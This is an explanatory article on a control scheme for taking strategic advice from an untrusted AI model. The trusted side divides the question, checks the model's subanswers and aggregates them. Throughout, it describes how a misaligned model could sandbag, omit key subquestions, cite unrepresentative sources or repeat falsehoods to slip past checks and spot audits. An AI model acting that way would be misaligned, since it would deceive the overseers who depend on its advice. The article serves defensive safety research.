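# Trusted aggregation of untrusted AI subanswers in strategic decisions

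## What the scheme is and why it is proposed

Trusted aggregation of untrusted subanswers is a way of taking advice from an AI model without having to trust it. An organisation facing a large, open-ended decision asks its most capable model only narrow questions whose answers it can check. A person, or a weaker model that the organisation trusts, then weighs the answers and writes the recommendation. The scheme belongs to the branch of AI safety research that plans for models that may be working against their users, and its structure comes from earlier research on splitting hard questions into easy ones.

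### Why strategic advice is hard to judge

A strategic question is an open-ended question about what to do, whose answer nobody can verify before the decision is due. Examples include whether a government office should build a laboratory and which line of research a company should drop. A strong model could help a good deal with such questions, since it can read more and compare more options than any adviser. But good advice and subtly poor advice look much the same at first, and the outcome that would distinguish them comes late and depends partly on luck. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, used the example of choosing between two designs for a public transit system, where learning from long-run results would mean waiting ten years for each new observation.

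In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) call work of this kind "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", meaning tasks that lack clear criteria of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They are writing about alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, but the description fits strategy well. They add that science has usually recovered from poor judgement because researchers build on a hypothesis, watch it fail and revise it. An office that takes a decision only once cannot do this. Similarly, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) is most hopeful about handing research to AI where people can evaluate the results by experiment or by formal methods such as proof. Most strategic advice cannot be evaluated in either way.

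The difficulties that Bowkis and colleagues describe arise even with a model that is trying to help. A model that is not trying to help may also sandbag, which means deliberately performing below its ability. Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* distinguishes a model that hides a skill it already has from one that avoids learning a skill its developers want it to have. An office seeking advice mostly has to worry about the first. Redwood Research also points out that sandbagging differs from most worries about misaligned AI, in which training makes a model score well on whatever people measure while its aims are wrong. A sandbagging model does badly despite training, so an account of sandbagging has to explain why training fails to remove it.

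For strategic questions the explanation is short. Training needs a signal of how well the model did, and in an earlier essay, *The “no sandbagging on checkable tasks” hypothesis* (2023), Carlsmith describes what happens when nobody can supply one. People can reward a model for ideas that look good to them, which is a different thing from rewarding ideas that work. A model able to produce excellent strategies could go on producing plausible ones, and training would have nothing to correct. (The essay's title refers to his conjecture, which he holds with some doubt, that developers can usually train this behaviour away where they can check the work.)

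Sandbagging is also hard to detect. It is a gap between what a model does and what it could do, and *Propensities Please* (2026) notes that what it could do may be unknown. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applies to language models a test that clinical psychologists use to detect people faking incapacity. Someone who does not know the answers to a forced-choice test scores at chance, so a score well below chance suggests that they know the right answers. When told to underperform, the small models in that study drifted towards particular answer positions instead, which is not the pattern the test is designed to detect. The test also needs an answer key, which no one has for a strategic question.

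Detecting sandbagging has gone poorly even on tasks with answer keys. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team train five models, some of them to underperform under certain conditions, while a second team tried to identify which ones. The second team classified one model correctly at first, and two once it could train the models itself. These rates come from a single team testing five models built to evade it, so they are weak evidence about models that nobody has trained to deceive. However, the tasks were all benchmarks with clear correct answers, and Taylor and colleagues expect that sandbagging may be harder to detect on open-ended tasks.

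### The scheme step by step

If nobody can tell whether a model has given its best strategic advice, one response is to stop asking it for that advice. The scheme divides the work between an untrusted model and a trusted side. The untrusted model is capable but may deliberately underperform or mislead, and its users treat it as if it might, whatever they believe. The trusted side includes the trusted aggregator, which is a human, a panel or a weaker model that the organisation assumes will not mislead it on purpose. The aggregator can still be slow, ignorant or wrong, because the assumption covers only its intentions.

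In a hypothetical example, an office is deciding whether to spend 40 million on a laboratory for testing AI systems. The laboratory will be worth 100 million to the office, before subtracting the cost, if the equipment arrives on time, the legislature passes a law requiring tests, and the office can hire enough staff. If any of these three conditions fails, the laboratory is worth nothing and the office has still spent the 40 million. Not building the laboratory is worth zero.

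1. **Dividing.** The strategic question goes in and a list of subquestions comes out. A subquestion is a narrow question that the trusted side derives from the strategic one. Here there are three. How likely is the equipment to arrive on time? How likely is the law to pass? How likely is the office to find enough staff?
2. **Answering.** The untrusted model receives the subquestions and returns a subanswer to each, with whatever evidence the trusted side has asked for. In the example, a model doing its honest best would return probabilities of 0.8 for the equipment, 0.8 for the law and 0.7 for the staff.
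3. **Checking.** The subanswers and their evidence go in, and the trusted side accepts, corrects or rejects each one. It might telephone the supplier, count the declared votes in the legislature, or look up how long similar offices took to recruit. An answer is checkable when the trusted side can establish whether it is correct, with a known error rate and at a cost it can afford.
4. **Aggregation.** The subanswers that survived go in, together with the payoffs and the office's own priorities, and a recommendation to build or not to build comes out. The aggregator may follow a formula or use its overall judgement.

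The office relies on the untrusted model for effort and knowledge, but it gives a subanswer no more weight than the check behind it can support. The trusted side has to do everything else. Whoever divides the question has to think of the conditions that matter, because if nobody asks about staffing, the office will overlook it however carefully it checks the other two answers. Whoever checks the answers has to know how often the checks fail. The aggregator has to weigh the results sensibly as well as honestly. The scheme therefore replaces a worry about the strong model's motives with a worry about the competence of weaker parties, which is an improvement only if those parties can do this work.

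The trusted side divides the question into subquestions itself because it cannot rely on the untrusted model to judge whether the list is complete. A commenter under *Can we safely automate alignment research?* pointed out that a reader can usually confirm a specific omission that a model identifies, but has no way to verify a model's claim that nothing is missing. The trusted side can still collect suggested subquestions from the untrusted model, but it cannot treat a lack of suggestions as evidence that the list is complete.

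### Origins in amplification and factored cognition

The pattern of dividing, answering and combining comes from iterated amplification, a training method that Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2018 for tasks too complicated for people to demonstrate or judge. A human expert, H, works with copies of a model, X. H thinks of a subquestion that would help answer the original question, and X answers it. After a fixed number of these rounds, H decides on a final answer. Developers then train X to predict that answer directly from the original question. H and X together should do slightly better than X alone, so the training improves X, which in turn improves the pair, and the cycle repeats. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines an "amplification operator" as the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to a model, and treats training the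 model to imitate the result as a separate step.

According to OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the paper, the method assumes that people can recognise the smaller components of a task and do very small pieces of it themselves. Its example is the defence of a computer network, which a person might split into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and the ways these attacks might interact. Such interactions are easy to forget when splitting a question into parts. In the transit example, Christiano and colleagues have separate copies of the model compare the usefulness and cost of the two designs and search each for risks, while the human combines the findings. They state that combining the findings involves value judgements, such as which risks to accept. They hoped that the model would learn those judgements and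 in time help with the combining as well.

Their evidence was modest. They tested the method on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64 points, and a hand-written program divided each problem in place of a person. The model learned almost as fast as one trained on the true answers. They acknowledged that the experiments gave no evidence about whether people can divide interesting real-world tasks.

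Ought, a non-profit research organisation, worked on that human side of the problem under the name factored cognition. Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes the aim as solving difficult problems by combining small contributions from individuals "who don't know the big picture". It opens with a thought experiment in which someone has 15 minutes to answer a question but can delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves. Each copy also has 15 minutes and might have 100 assistants of its own. The question is how much such a tree of short tasks could accomplish, and what it could not. Ought built software for this kind of delegation and ran experiments with it. Its interest in narrow contexts came from machine learning, since a model can learn to imitate a record of many small explicit steps. Narrow contexts may also appeal to an office that distrusts its model, because a model that sees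 only a question about delivery dates has less information it could use to bias the decision, although a capable model may guess what the question is for.

Amplification uses the combined answer as training data. Developers discard the division into subquestions after training, and the trained model may reach its answers in a quite different way. If all goes well, the result is a fully automated system that answers the large question on its own. The scheme described here uses the combined answer as advice and trains no model on it. The subquestions, subanswers and checks stay on file, so a director who doubts the recommendation can look up the hiring estimate and see what supports it.

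That change means a single round of work has to achieve more. Christiano and colleagues needed the human and the copies together to do only slightly better than one copy alone, because repeated training would build on a small gain. An office that goes through the steps once gets only the gain from that round.

The scheme and amplification also differ in what they assume about the model. Christiano and colleagues thought copies of X had an advantage over human organisations because they bring no politics or conflicting interests, since each has learned only to solve the problem it receives. The scheme does not assume this, so it checks the subanswers before they reach the person who combines them, whereas amplification passes them on unchecked.

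### Compared with a direct request and with debate

The office could instead ask the strong model whether to build the laboratory and read its reasons. This takes little work, and if the model is honest, the office gets the benefit of all its ability, including ideas that fit no subquestion. For example, the model might suggest that renting an existing laboratory would be better than either option being considered. But if the model is holding back, the office gets a fluent essay against building, with no obvious place to start checking it. Under the scheme, the same model has to estimate recruitment as a number, which someone can compare with past recruitment. The drawback is that the office would miss the option of renting, because nobody thought to ask about it.

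Debate keeps the large question whole and has two models argue over the answer. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training the models to take turns making short statements, after which a human judge decides which one gave the most true and useful information. One side's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The proposal assumes that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues present as something to test in each setting. In their first experiment, two programs argued over which handwritten digit an image showed. Debate raised the accuracy of a weak judge, which saw only six pixels, from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent. This result is encouraging, but the task is very different from a budget decision.

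A debate judge has an easier job than the aggregator in one respect, because a debate follows a single line of argument down to a point the judge can settle. If the models disagree about the laboratory, they may end up arguing over one senator's vote, and the judge never has to weigh that vote against the labour market. An aggregator has to weigh all the branches. But debate relies on an opponent that is both willing and able to find the flaw, which an aggregator doesn't need. The opponent may be unwilling if the two debaters are copies of one sandbagging model, or unable if a dishonest debater can make an argument too tangled for an honest one to refute.

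Whether the scheme is worthwhile depends on two questions. The first is how much of the strong model's advantage over the trusted side remains after the dividing and checking, which can be called retained value. If the office could have estimated the three probabilities nearly as well by itself, the scheme adds a lot of procedure for little gain. The second is whether aggregation is the bottleneck, the step whose improvement would most improve the final advice. Bowkis and colleagues give a reason to suspect that it is. They argue that correct pieces of research can still add up to an overconfident conclusion, and that existing methods of supervision by decomposition treat the recombining as straightforward. An office with three sound probabilities can still combine them badly, and then a stronger model or a stricter check would do little for its decision.

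## Dividing a strategic question into subquestions

The three subquestions in the example came from three conditions the office already knew. Real decisions seldom start with such a list, so someone on the trusted side has to turn "should we build this laboratory?" into questions that the untrusted model can usefully answer.

### What makes a subquestion useful

A subquestion should be narrow enough for one person to keep all of it in mind along with the evidence for its answer. "Is the staffing plan realistic?" is too broad because it mixes salaries, the supply of engineers and the speed of government recruitment, and an adviser could defend almost any answer by stressing one of them. A narrower subquestion is "What share of their engineering vacancies did comparable public laboratories fill within six months?", which has a single answer.

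That second version can also be checked against recruitment records. But some narrow questions can't be checked. For example, nobody can verify the answer to "Will this senator vote for the law?" before the vote. The trusted side can instead ask how the senator voted on similar bills, but then someone has to judge how well that record predicts the next vote.

The answer must also be able to change the decision. If the office would build the laboratory regardless of delivery times, it has no reason to ask about them.

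Finally, the wording should not reveal which answer favours which option. "How likely is the equipment to arrive on time?" fails because a model trying to stop the laboratory can easily infer that a low number helps. "How many weeks did this supplier take to deliver each of its last twenty orders?" is safer if the office keeps its deadline secret. A capable model will probably infer that long delays count against a project, but not how long a delay has to be before it matters. But a question can be harder to answer well when its purpose is hidden. A model told about the laboratory might point out that the supplier's last twenty orders were for a simpler machine.

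### Ranking subquestions by value of information

Checking takes time, so the office needs to know which questions are worth it. Decision analysts rank questions by their value of information, which is the expected payoff of the best choice made after learning the answer minus the expected payoff of the best choice made now.

Suppose that before asking the model anything, the office roughly guesses probabilities of 0.8 for the equipment, 0.8 for the law and 0.7 for the staff. If the conditions are independent, all three hold with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.448. Building is then worth 0.448 × 100 − 40 = 4.8 million on average, so the office would build.

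Suppose the office could learn for certain whether it will find enough staff. With probability 0.7 the answer is yes, the chance of success rises to 0.64, and building is worth 24 million. With probability 0.3 the answer is no, and the office keeps its 40 million and gains nothing. On average it gains 0.7 × 24 = 16.8 million, 12 million more than by deciding now, so it should pay at most 12 million for the answer. The same calculation gives 8 million each for the equipment and legal questions.

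No adviser can be certain about next year's recruitment, so the realistic value is lower. Suppose good research would move the staffing estimate to either 0.9 or 0.5, with equal chances. Building is worth 17.6 million at 0.9 but would lose 8 million on average at 0.5, so the office would not build in the second case. The average result is 8.8 million, and the research is worth 4 million. If the research could only move the estimate to 0.75 or 0.65, the office would build in both cases and the research would be worth nothing. Building breaks even at a staffing probability of 0.625, so a question about staffing has value only if its answer might move the estimate below that.

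Learning all three answers for certain is worth about 22 million, less than the 28 million total of their separate values, because once the office knows it cannot hire, the delivery date no longer matters. It makes sense to ask about staffing first and then recalculate the value of the other two answers. But a telephone call to the supplier costs almost nothing, so the equipment question may be worth asking before commissioning a labour market survey, even though the survey would be more informative.

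The method can fail because it depends on the office's own first guesses. If the office were wrongly 99 per cent sure that the law would pass, the law question would be worth only 0.4 million and would drop to the bottom of the list, even though the project might fail because of it. The method also cannot value a question that nobody has thought of.

### Whether a model can name the questions that matter

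The trusted side chooses the subquestions mainly because a hostile model could leave out an important one without giving any false answers. There is also some evidence that even a model with no hostile motive would choose subquestions poorly.

*Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) defines a crux as a subquestion that a model answers differently from one run to the next, and where a different answer might have changed the conclusion. For example, if a model forecasts the same bankruptcy thirty times and the forecasts disagree about how much cash the company holds, then the amount of cash is a crux. The paper compares three ways of finding cruxes: asking a model in advance what they will be, identifying them from a single finished forecast, and producing many forecasts, then comparing them in pairs to collect the factual points on which each pair disagrees.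 The third method requires the most computation.

The forecasts covered 59 games in the American college basketball tournament, with nine forecasts per game, and 15 events on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, with about 30 forecasts per event. To compare the cruxes a model predicted with those its forecasts turned out to have, Reber and colleagues took up to 25 from each list, grouped the ones with the same meaning, and counted the groups with cruxes from both lists. They then shuffled the labels showing which list each crux came from and counted again. If the two lists were about the same things, shuffling should barely change the count.

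In basketball, 13.4 per cent of the groups contained both kinds of crux, against 39.2 per cent after shuffling. On Metaculus the figures were 39.9 and 70.9 per cent. The overlap fell below the shuffled figure in 55 of the 59 games and 13 of the 15 events. The predicted cruxes were different questions from the ones that divided the forecasts, though not necessarily bad ones. Before a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, for example, one predicted crux was whether free throws would be decisive, while the forecasts disagreed about matters such as how often Iowa State had forced its opponents to lose the ball in an earlier game. Some of the difference was in the level of detail. When the prompt asked for more specific cruxes, the gap in basketball shrank from 24.7 to 16.4 points.

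Reading one finished forecast worked better than asking in advance, but in basketball it recovered only 28.6 per cent of the cruxes found by comparing many forecasts.

These numbers have several limitations. Most of the models were small. On Metaculus, the model that predicted the cruxes saw only the text of the question, while the forecasting model could search the web. A language model decided which cruxes had the same meaning, and nobody compared its decisions with human ones. The count also gives a trivial omission the same weight as a decisive one, and Reber and colleagues leave weighting by value of information to future work. They do cite a separate benchmark, CruxBench, which measures importance more directly by scoring a model's chosen crux on how far a prediction market moves once people learn the answer. The strongest model also did poorly there, scoring 0.016 bits against 0.007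 for picking a moment at random.

The office should try to answer the whole question many times before dividing it. It could have a model write nine short recommendations on the laboratory, then look for the facts on which they disagree. In the basketball data, five forecasts produced 61 per cent of the distinct cruxes found with all nine. The weaker trusted model is the better choice for this task because a point on which every run agrees never shows up as a crux. An untrusted model could therefore keep staffing off the list by giving the same false staffing figure each time.

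### Whether division improves human estimates

People divided hard estimates into easier ones long before language models existed, and psychologists have tested whether it helps. The results are mixed.

In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) studied estimates made by multiplication, such as estimating a country's yearly tyre sales from the number of cars and the number of tyres per car. They expected dividing a question this way to help only with quantities that are both extreme and very uncertain. When they reanalysed two earlier studies, they found that it had improved accuracy on nine problems of that kind but not on six others. They then ran their own experiments, with 280 people and ten problems, and again found the improvement where they had expected it.

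Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993), in *Divide and conquer?*, asked people for probability distributions over uncertain quantities from an almanac, either directly or by way of components. Dividing the quantity had no significant effect on the accuracy of the middle estimate or on calibration, meaning how well the stated ranges matched the truth. However, people who estimated directly tended to guess too low, while people who divided tended to guess too high. Whether the experimenter or the subject chose the components also made no difference to accuracy. This is mildly good news for an office that must write its own subquestions, although almanac quantities are much simpler than a budget decision.

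Dividing a question reduces random error only when the parts are easier to estimate than the whole. Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988), in *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, derived a formula that gives the random error in a combined estimate from the properties of its components. In the laboratory example, suppose each of the three probabilities has an independent random error of about 0.1 (one standard deviation). Their product, 0.448, then also has an error of about 0.1. If the office could have estimated the overall chance of success directly to within 0.1, dividing the question did not reduce the error.

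Dividing a question into parts sometimes improves the estimate. Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher (1996), in *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, gave graduate business students 32 general knowledge questions. The students answered some directly. For others, they first considered a related event and estimated how likely the answer was with and without it, and a formula combined the parts. The combined estimates were more accurate than the direct ones, and more consistent when the students repeated the questionnaire.

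The forum post *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak* quotes a 2006 review of forecasting research by Lawrence and colleagues, which found that few studies had compared divided forecasts with a control group. The review also warns that division can reduce accuracy, for instance when the parts are less familiar than the whole or when the extra questions tire people out. A commenter on the post notes that people who divide a question also think about it for longer, so some of the reported gains may come from the extra effort.

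On this evidence, the office should not expect better advice just from dividing the question. In these experiments the same person answered the parts and the whole, whereas in the scheme the parts go to a model that knows more than the office does, and any large gain would have to come from that extra knowledge. The studies do help with deciding where to divide, since a number the office has almost no idea about is a good candidate for division, while a familiar one is better left whole. It would also be sensible to check what share of comparable laboratories ended up in regular use, and to revisit the three estimates if that share is far from 0.448.

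### What division loses

People and models working on parts of a question no longer see the whole. In 2020 Ought measured the harm this does when judges evaluate an argument one step at a time. An expert read a Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. Either way, the expert then built the best case for the claim as a tree, with subclaims supporting the claim and short quotations from the review supporting the subclaims. A different expert added quotations that undermined each step. Judges who had not read the review saw one step in isolation and estimated how likely it was to hold. A claim counted as true only if all its steps passed.

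The analysis covers 49 trees and 2,722 judgments. Each tree came in three versions: the bare claim (depth 0), the claim with quotations (depth 1), and the claim with subclaims and quotations (depth 2). At depth 2, the method accepted 11 claims, 10 of which were true, for a precision of 0.91. In total, 24 claims were true, so its recall was 0.42. It classified 69% of the claims correctly, compared with 51% for calling every claim false.

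These figures are probably too high, because Ought chose the settings after seeing the data. One setting determined how to merge several judgments of the same step, and the other set the threshold the merged judgment had to exceed for the step to pass. The best results came from taking nearly the lowest judgment and using a threshold of 23 per cent. With the median judgment and a threshold of 75 per cent, accuracy fell to 0.55. The same tuning also produced an accuracy of 0.55 at depth 0, where judges saw only the claim and were guessing. The results depended this much on the settings because judges disagreed widely about the same step and tended to believe what they read, even when the claim was false.

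The most instructive errors were false claims that passed. At the middling setting Ought used for this part of the analysis, nine false claims passed, and in eight of those cases the judges had overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the reviewer discussed the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading, but not that the politics was the reason for the excitement. In fact, the reviewer admired the film's artistic treatment of history. Each subclaim looked relevant, and together they seemed to cover the claim. The expert who wrote the rebuttals could not point out the gap, because a rebuttal had to be a quotation and the review contained no sentence that showed it.

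In other cases, context was missing. Quotations about "rich kids" and "brats" seemed to support a claim that a film was about high school activists. The rest of the review made clear that the activists were older, but the clues were scattered over several thousand characters of text, and a rebuttal had room for about 200.

The aggregator in the laboratory example has an advantage over these judges because it reads all the subanswers together, but it can still make the same mistake. Three well-supported answers about equipment, law and staff look like a complete case, and nothing in them indicates that a fourth question is missing.

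In 2018 the same organisation had tried a more extreme form of division, recruiting 103 programmers to solve mathematical programming problems in relay. Each person worked for ten minutes and then passed notes and code to someone who had not seen the problem before. A single player would have needed between 20 and 90 minutes per problem. The group worked for 48 hours in all and solved four of the 40 problems it started. Many players used up their ten minutes reading what others had written. On one problem, 41 people in turn worked on a program with an error in a single line, and the error was still there at the end. Players made the most progress when the previous player had left a clear and self-contained next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. The organisers drew few conclusions, because the players were inexperienced and spread thinly over the problems, and nobody had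 run a proper comparison with people working alone. The relay also had no one whose job was to divide the problem, so it is better evidence about the difficulty of handing over half-finished work than about answering well-chosen subquestions.

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen et al., 2023) reports an early test of how much accuracy a language model loses when it answers subquestions without their context. A model from the generation of Claude 1.3 answered 1,200 multiple-choice questions. It got 86.0 per cent right when it reasoned step by step before answering, and 79.7 per cent when it was given a few worked examples but wrote no reasoning. When it wrote subquestions, answered each one in a separate context without seeing the original question, and then combined the answers, it got 81.8 per cent. Isolating the subquestions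 therefore lost about two thirds of the accuracy that step-by-step reasoning had added, partly because the model sometimes wrote subquestions that made no sense on their own.

Isolating the subquestions was meant to make the written reasoning more faithful, meaning closer to whatever actually produced the answer, and by the study's measures it did. When Radhakrishnan and colleagues inserted a mistake into the written reasoning, the final answer changed in 33.6 per cent of cases with isolated subquestions but only 9.6 per cent with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, which suggests that the model had often been ignoring its step-by-step reasoning. When they added a remark in which the user suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by 21.3 points with step-by-step reasoning and by 9.2 points with isolated subquestions. That supports the advice to keep the purpose of a subquestion out of its wording,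 since a model that cannot see the preferred answer is less able to favour it. However, the experiment tested only whether a model drifts towards a hint, so it does not show how isolation would affect a model pursuing an outcome of its own. The study also used a single model that is now several generations old, so the size of the accuracy loss may not carry over to current ones.

### Wentworth's objection

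John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks anyone who has worked at a company should have expected the relay's result. He argues against schemes of this kind because people are bad at dividing hard problems, and he thinks we already have plenty of evidence of this. Firms would profit greatly if they could split any piece of thinking into small independent tasks, and they mostly can't. In his view, honest and well-meaning staff don't solve the problem, because the hard part is coordinating the work and specifying exactly what one part needs from another. A colleague who agreed with him described engineering projects in which the best fix for a problem with a laser was to change an algorithm, which someone who knew only about lasers would never have proposed.

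One of Wentworth's examples closely resembles the office's situation. A business owner who knows what a contract should achieve but knows no law works with a lawyer who doesn't know the business. Wentworth expects that an owner with legal training would write a better contract than the two of them together. He sees no general method for closing this gap, although owners and lawyers have had centuries and strong financial reasons to find one. He argued one-sidedly on purpose, and said that his considered views are usually kinder.

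Some replies pointed out differences between models and employees. Copies of one model don't compete for promotion, and a firm that works out an elaborate procedure for cooperation can give it to every copy without extra work, whereas human staff each have to learn it. Wentworth accepted the point about procedures and said that people should test it. He was not persuaded that a structure far larger than any human bureaucracy might behave differently, since bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. Another reply defended the method specifically against the evidence from the relay. The commenter had predicted that ten minutes per person would be too short, and would have been more hopeful about thirty.

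The reply about competing interests is little use to an office that distrusts its model. But the scheme requires much less than the plans Wentworth attacked, which aimed to solve alignment research by repeatedly dividing problems. In those plans, one part that doesn't divide well can spoil the result. The office needs to divide only one decision, once, and can use another method if the question doesn't split well. The question of whether to build a laboratory that needs equipment, a law and staff splits fairly well, but what kind of laboratory to build probably doesn't, because the choice of equipment affects which staff the laboratory needs, and both depend on what the law requires.

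The contract example is harder to answer. The owner is at a disadvantage because he doesn't know what the law makes possible, so he doesn't know what to ask for. The office has the same problem with its model.

### Which losses a larger tree could repair

Some of these losses come from dividing too little. Of the nine false claims that passed in the film experiment, eight involved steps too complicated for the judges, and such steps can be split again. In six of the twelve cases where a true claim failed, the evidence was ambiguous or indirect. For example, a reviewer conveyed approval through the tone of a whole paragraph, which a few short quotations could not reproduce. Ought proposed that deeper trees might help in these cases but had not tried them.

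When every step must pass a check, a true claim with more steps is more likely to be rejected. If each sound step passes 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a true claim has a 0.81 probability of being accepted with four steps and 0.36 with twenty. More subquestions therefore call for more reliable checks, or for a way of combining the answers that tolerates some failed checks.

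A larger tree helps much less with missing evidence, because each added judge still sees only one small part and cannot tell what is absent. Ought suggested letting the second expert object in their own words as well as by quotation, so that someone who had read the whole review could write "nothing here shows why the reviewer was glad". The office could similarly give one person the entire file and ask them to look only for gaps.

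Every subquestion comes from the choice between building a laboratory and not building one, so splitting the subquestions further won't reveal an option that nobody thought of, such as renting an existing laboratory. The office has to look for such options before it divides the question, while it is still deciding which options to compare. It can use suggestions from the untrusted model at that stage, since it can easily check a proposal to rent by telephoning the owners. If the model's suggestions omit a laboratory that is for rent, the office has to find it some other way.

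## Checking the subanswers

Once the untrusted model has answered, the trusted side has to decide which answers to accept. It can go wrong by accepting a false answer or by rejecting a true one.

The five main kinds of check, in rough order of strength, are exact computation or formal proof, comparison with a source, independent repetition by another model or person, spot checks by an expert, and scoring against later events. The table lists what each could offer on the three subquestions about the laboratory.

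| Check | Equipment on time? | Law passes? | Enough staff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact computation | Average delay over past orders | Number of votes still needed | Share of past vacancies filled |
| Comparison with a source | Delivery records from the supplier's customers | Official record of votes on similar bills | Recruitment records of similar laboratories |
| Independent repetition | Second estimate from the same records | Second estimate from the same records | Second estimate from the same records |
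| Expert spot check | Engineer who has bought similar machines | Former legislative clerk | Recruiter of engineers |
| Later events | Delivery date, after the office has paid | The vote, perhaps before the decision | Hiring, after the office has paid |

Most of these checks apply to the facts behind an estimate, not to the estimate itself. The office can confirm that a supplier delivered sixteen of its last twenty orders on time, but not that the next order has an 80% chance of arriving on time.

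### Exact computation and formal proof

If the model claims that twenty delivery times average 31 weeks, anyone can check the average in a spreadsheet without relying on the model's honesty. Mathematical claims can be checked in the same way if they come with a formal proof. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules.

The weak point of checking subanswers by formal proof is the translation of the original question into a formal statement. If the model does the translating, it may prove something other than what was asked. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) examined this problem for mathematical statements that models translated into Lean. The paper's own system produced valid Lean code for 87.2 per cent of the statements, but two language models acting as judges accepted only 57.7 per cent as valid and faithful to the original.

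Translation errors can also be more common in incorrect proof steps, where they can hide the mistake a check should catch. *LeanSide* (2026) had experts compare students' proof steps with a system's Lean versions, and they found the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. Often the student had made a small mistake, Lean would not accept the step as written, and the system fixed it without flagging the change. *M2F* (2026), which translates whole textbooks, has a human expert confirm that each statement it sets out to prove matches its source, because models reviewing other models may share their failures.

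Few strategic subquestions call for a formal proof, but a spreadsheet, like a proof, can be correct and still not settle the subquestion. For example, a formula might correctly average the delays of all the orders that arrived but leave out the ones the supplier cancelled. Someone on the trusted side therefore has to read the formula as well as the result.

### Comparison with a source

The office can compare a claimed recruitment rate with the records it came from. Models get this kind of claim wrong fairly often, even when nobody suspects them of having a motive to mislead. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark of AI research tools in which the cited page supported the claim 78 to 94 per cent of the time, depending on the tool. In the paper's own tests, 3 to 13 per cent of the cited web addresses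 were fabricated.

An accurate quotation from an unrepresentative source is much harder to catch than a fabricated address, because the quotation matches its source. A model could steer the office against the laboratory by citing the three public laboratories with the worst recruitment and reporting each one correctly. The office should therefore decide which laboratories are comparable and ask them for their records, instead of following the model's links. It also has to consider whether the records are right, which it can't establish by comparing them with the model's quotations.

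### Independent repetition

Asking a question twice is useful only if the second attempt is unlikely to repeat the first one's mistake, and the same model often will repeat it. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers collected by 53 participants in a graduate computer science course, with 50 answers per question in each setting. On GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80 per cent of the time in 77 per cent of cases, and in 48 per cent of those cases the answer was wrong. Current models get many more of these questions right, so that error rate won't apply to them, but a model can still be consistent for reasons unrelated to the truth, and an untrusted model can also repeat a falsehood on purpose.

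A second model is a better test. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, had one model answer a question and a second model read the answer. They then measured how improbable the second model found the wording. If it assigned probability p₁ to the first token (a word or part of a word), p₂ to the next and so on up to p_T, the score is

exp(−(log p₁ + … + log p_T) / T).

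An answer whose tokens all had probability 0.5 scores 2, and one whose tokens all had probability 0.1 scores 10. A high score suggests an error.

Gorbett and Jana measured how well the score separates wrong answers from right ones by calculating the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing would give 0.5. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the average over 15 pairs of models was 0.73, compared with 0.59 for a score based on the first model's own uncertainty. The advantage came from confident errors, which are wrong answers that the first model gave a high probability and the second model gave a low one.

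Having the second model answer the question itself and then comparing the two answers worked better still, giving values between 0.76 and 0.90 on the four benchmarks. Asking the second model whether the first one's answer was correct gave values between 0.51 and 0.60, barely better than guessing. All these models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may judge better. Still, the result suggests that the office should have its trusted model answer each subquestion before it sees the strong model's answer.

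Disagreement signals error only when the second model has knowledge the first lacks, or at least makes different mistakes. On MMLU, a second model of similar ability from a different family detected errors as well as a much stronger one. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, stronger second models did clearly better (0.78 against 0.59). For one pair with nearly equal accuracy, the score fell to 0.42, meaning the second model, if anything, assigned lower probability to right answers than to wrong ones.

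In every pair that Gorbett and Jana tested, the second model was at least as accurate as the first. The office's trusted model, by contrast, is the weaker one, so it may disagree simply because it lacks the relevant knowledge. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) reports that, on business and finance questions, model judges without a reference answer matched human experts mainly on questions the judges could have answered themselves. Agreement between models is also weaker evidence if they share errors. On this evidence, disagreement is a good way to choose which subanswers an expert checks, but the office should not accept a subanswer just because the models agree.

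### Expert spot checks

An expert can trace a figure to its origin and notice when it is implausible, but usually has time for only a few. Suppose the model has reported how long each of the supplier's last twenty orders took, and three of the twenty figures are false. The expert picks five at random and checks them perfectly. There are C(20,5) = 15,504 ways to choose five figures, and C(17,5) = 6,188 of these include only true ones. The expert therefore catches at least one false figure with probability

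1 − 6,188 / 15,504 ≈ 0.60.

Raising the probability of catching a false figure to 95 per cent would take twelve checks. If the expert recognises a false figure only 80 per cent of the time, five checks have about a 50 per cent chance of catching one. If only one of the twenty figures is false, five checks have a 25 per cent chance of finding it, even if the expert recognises every false figure they check. Random audits can therefore easily miss a single lie that decides the outcome, though they are good at exposing widespread falsification.

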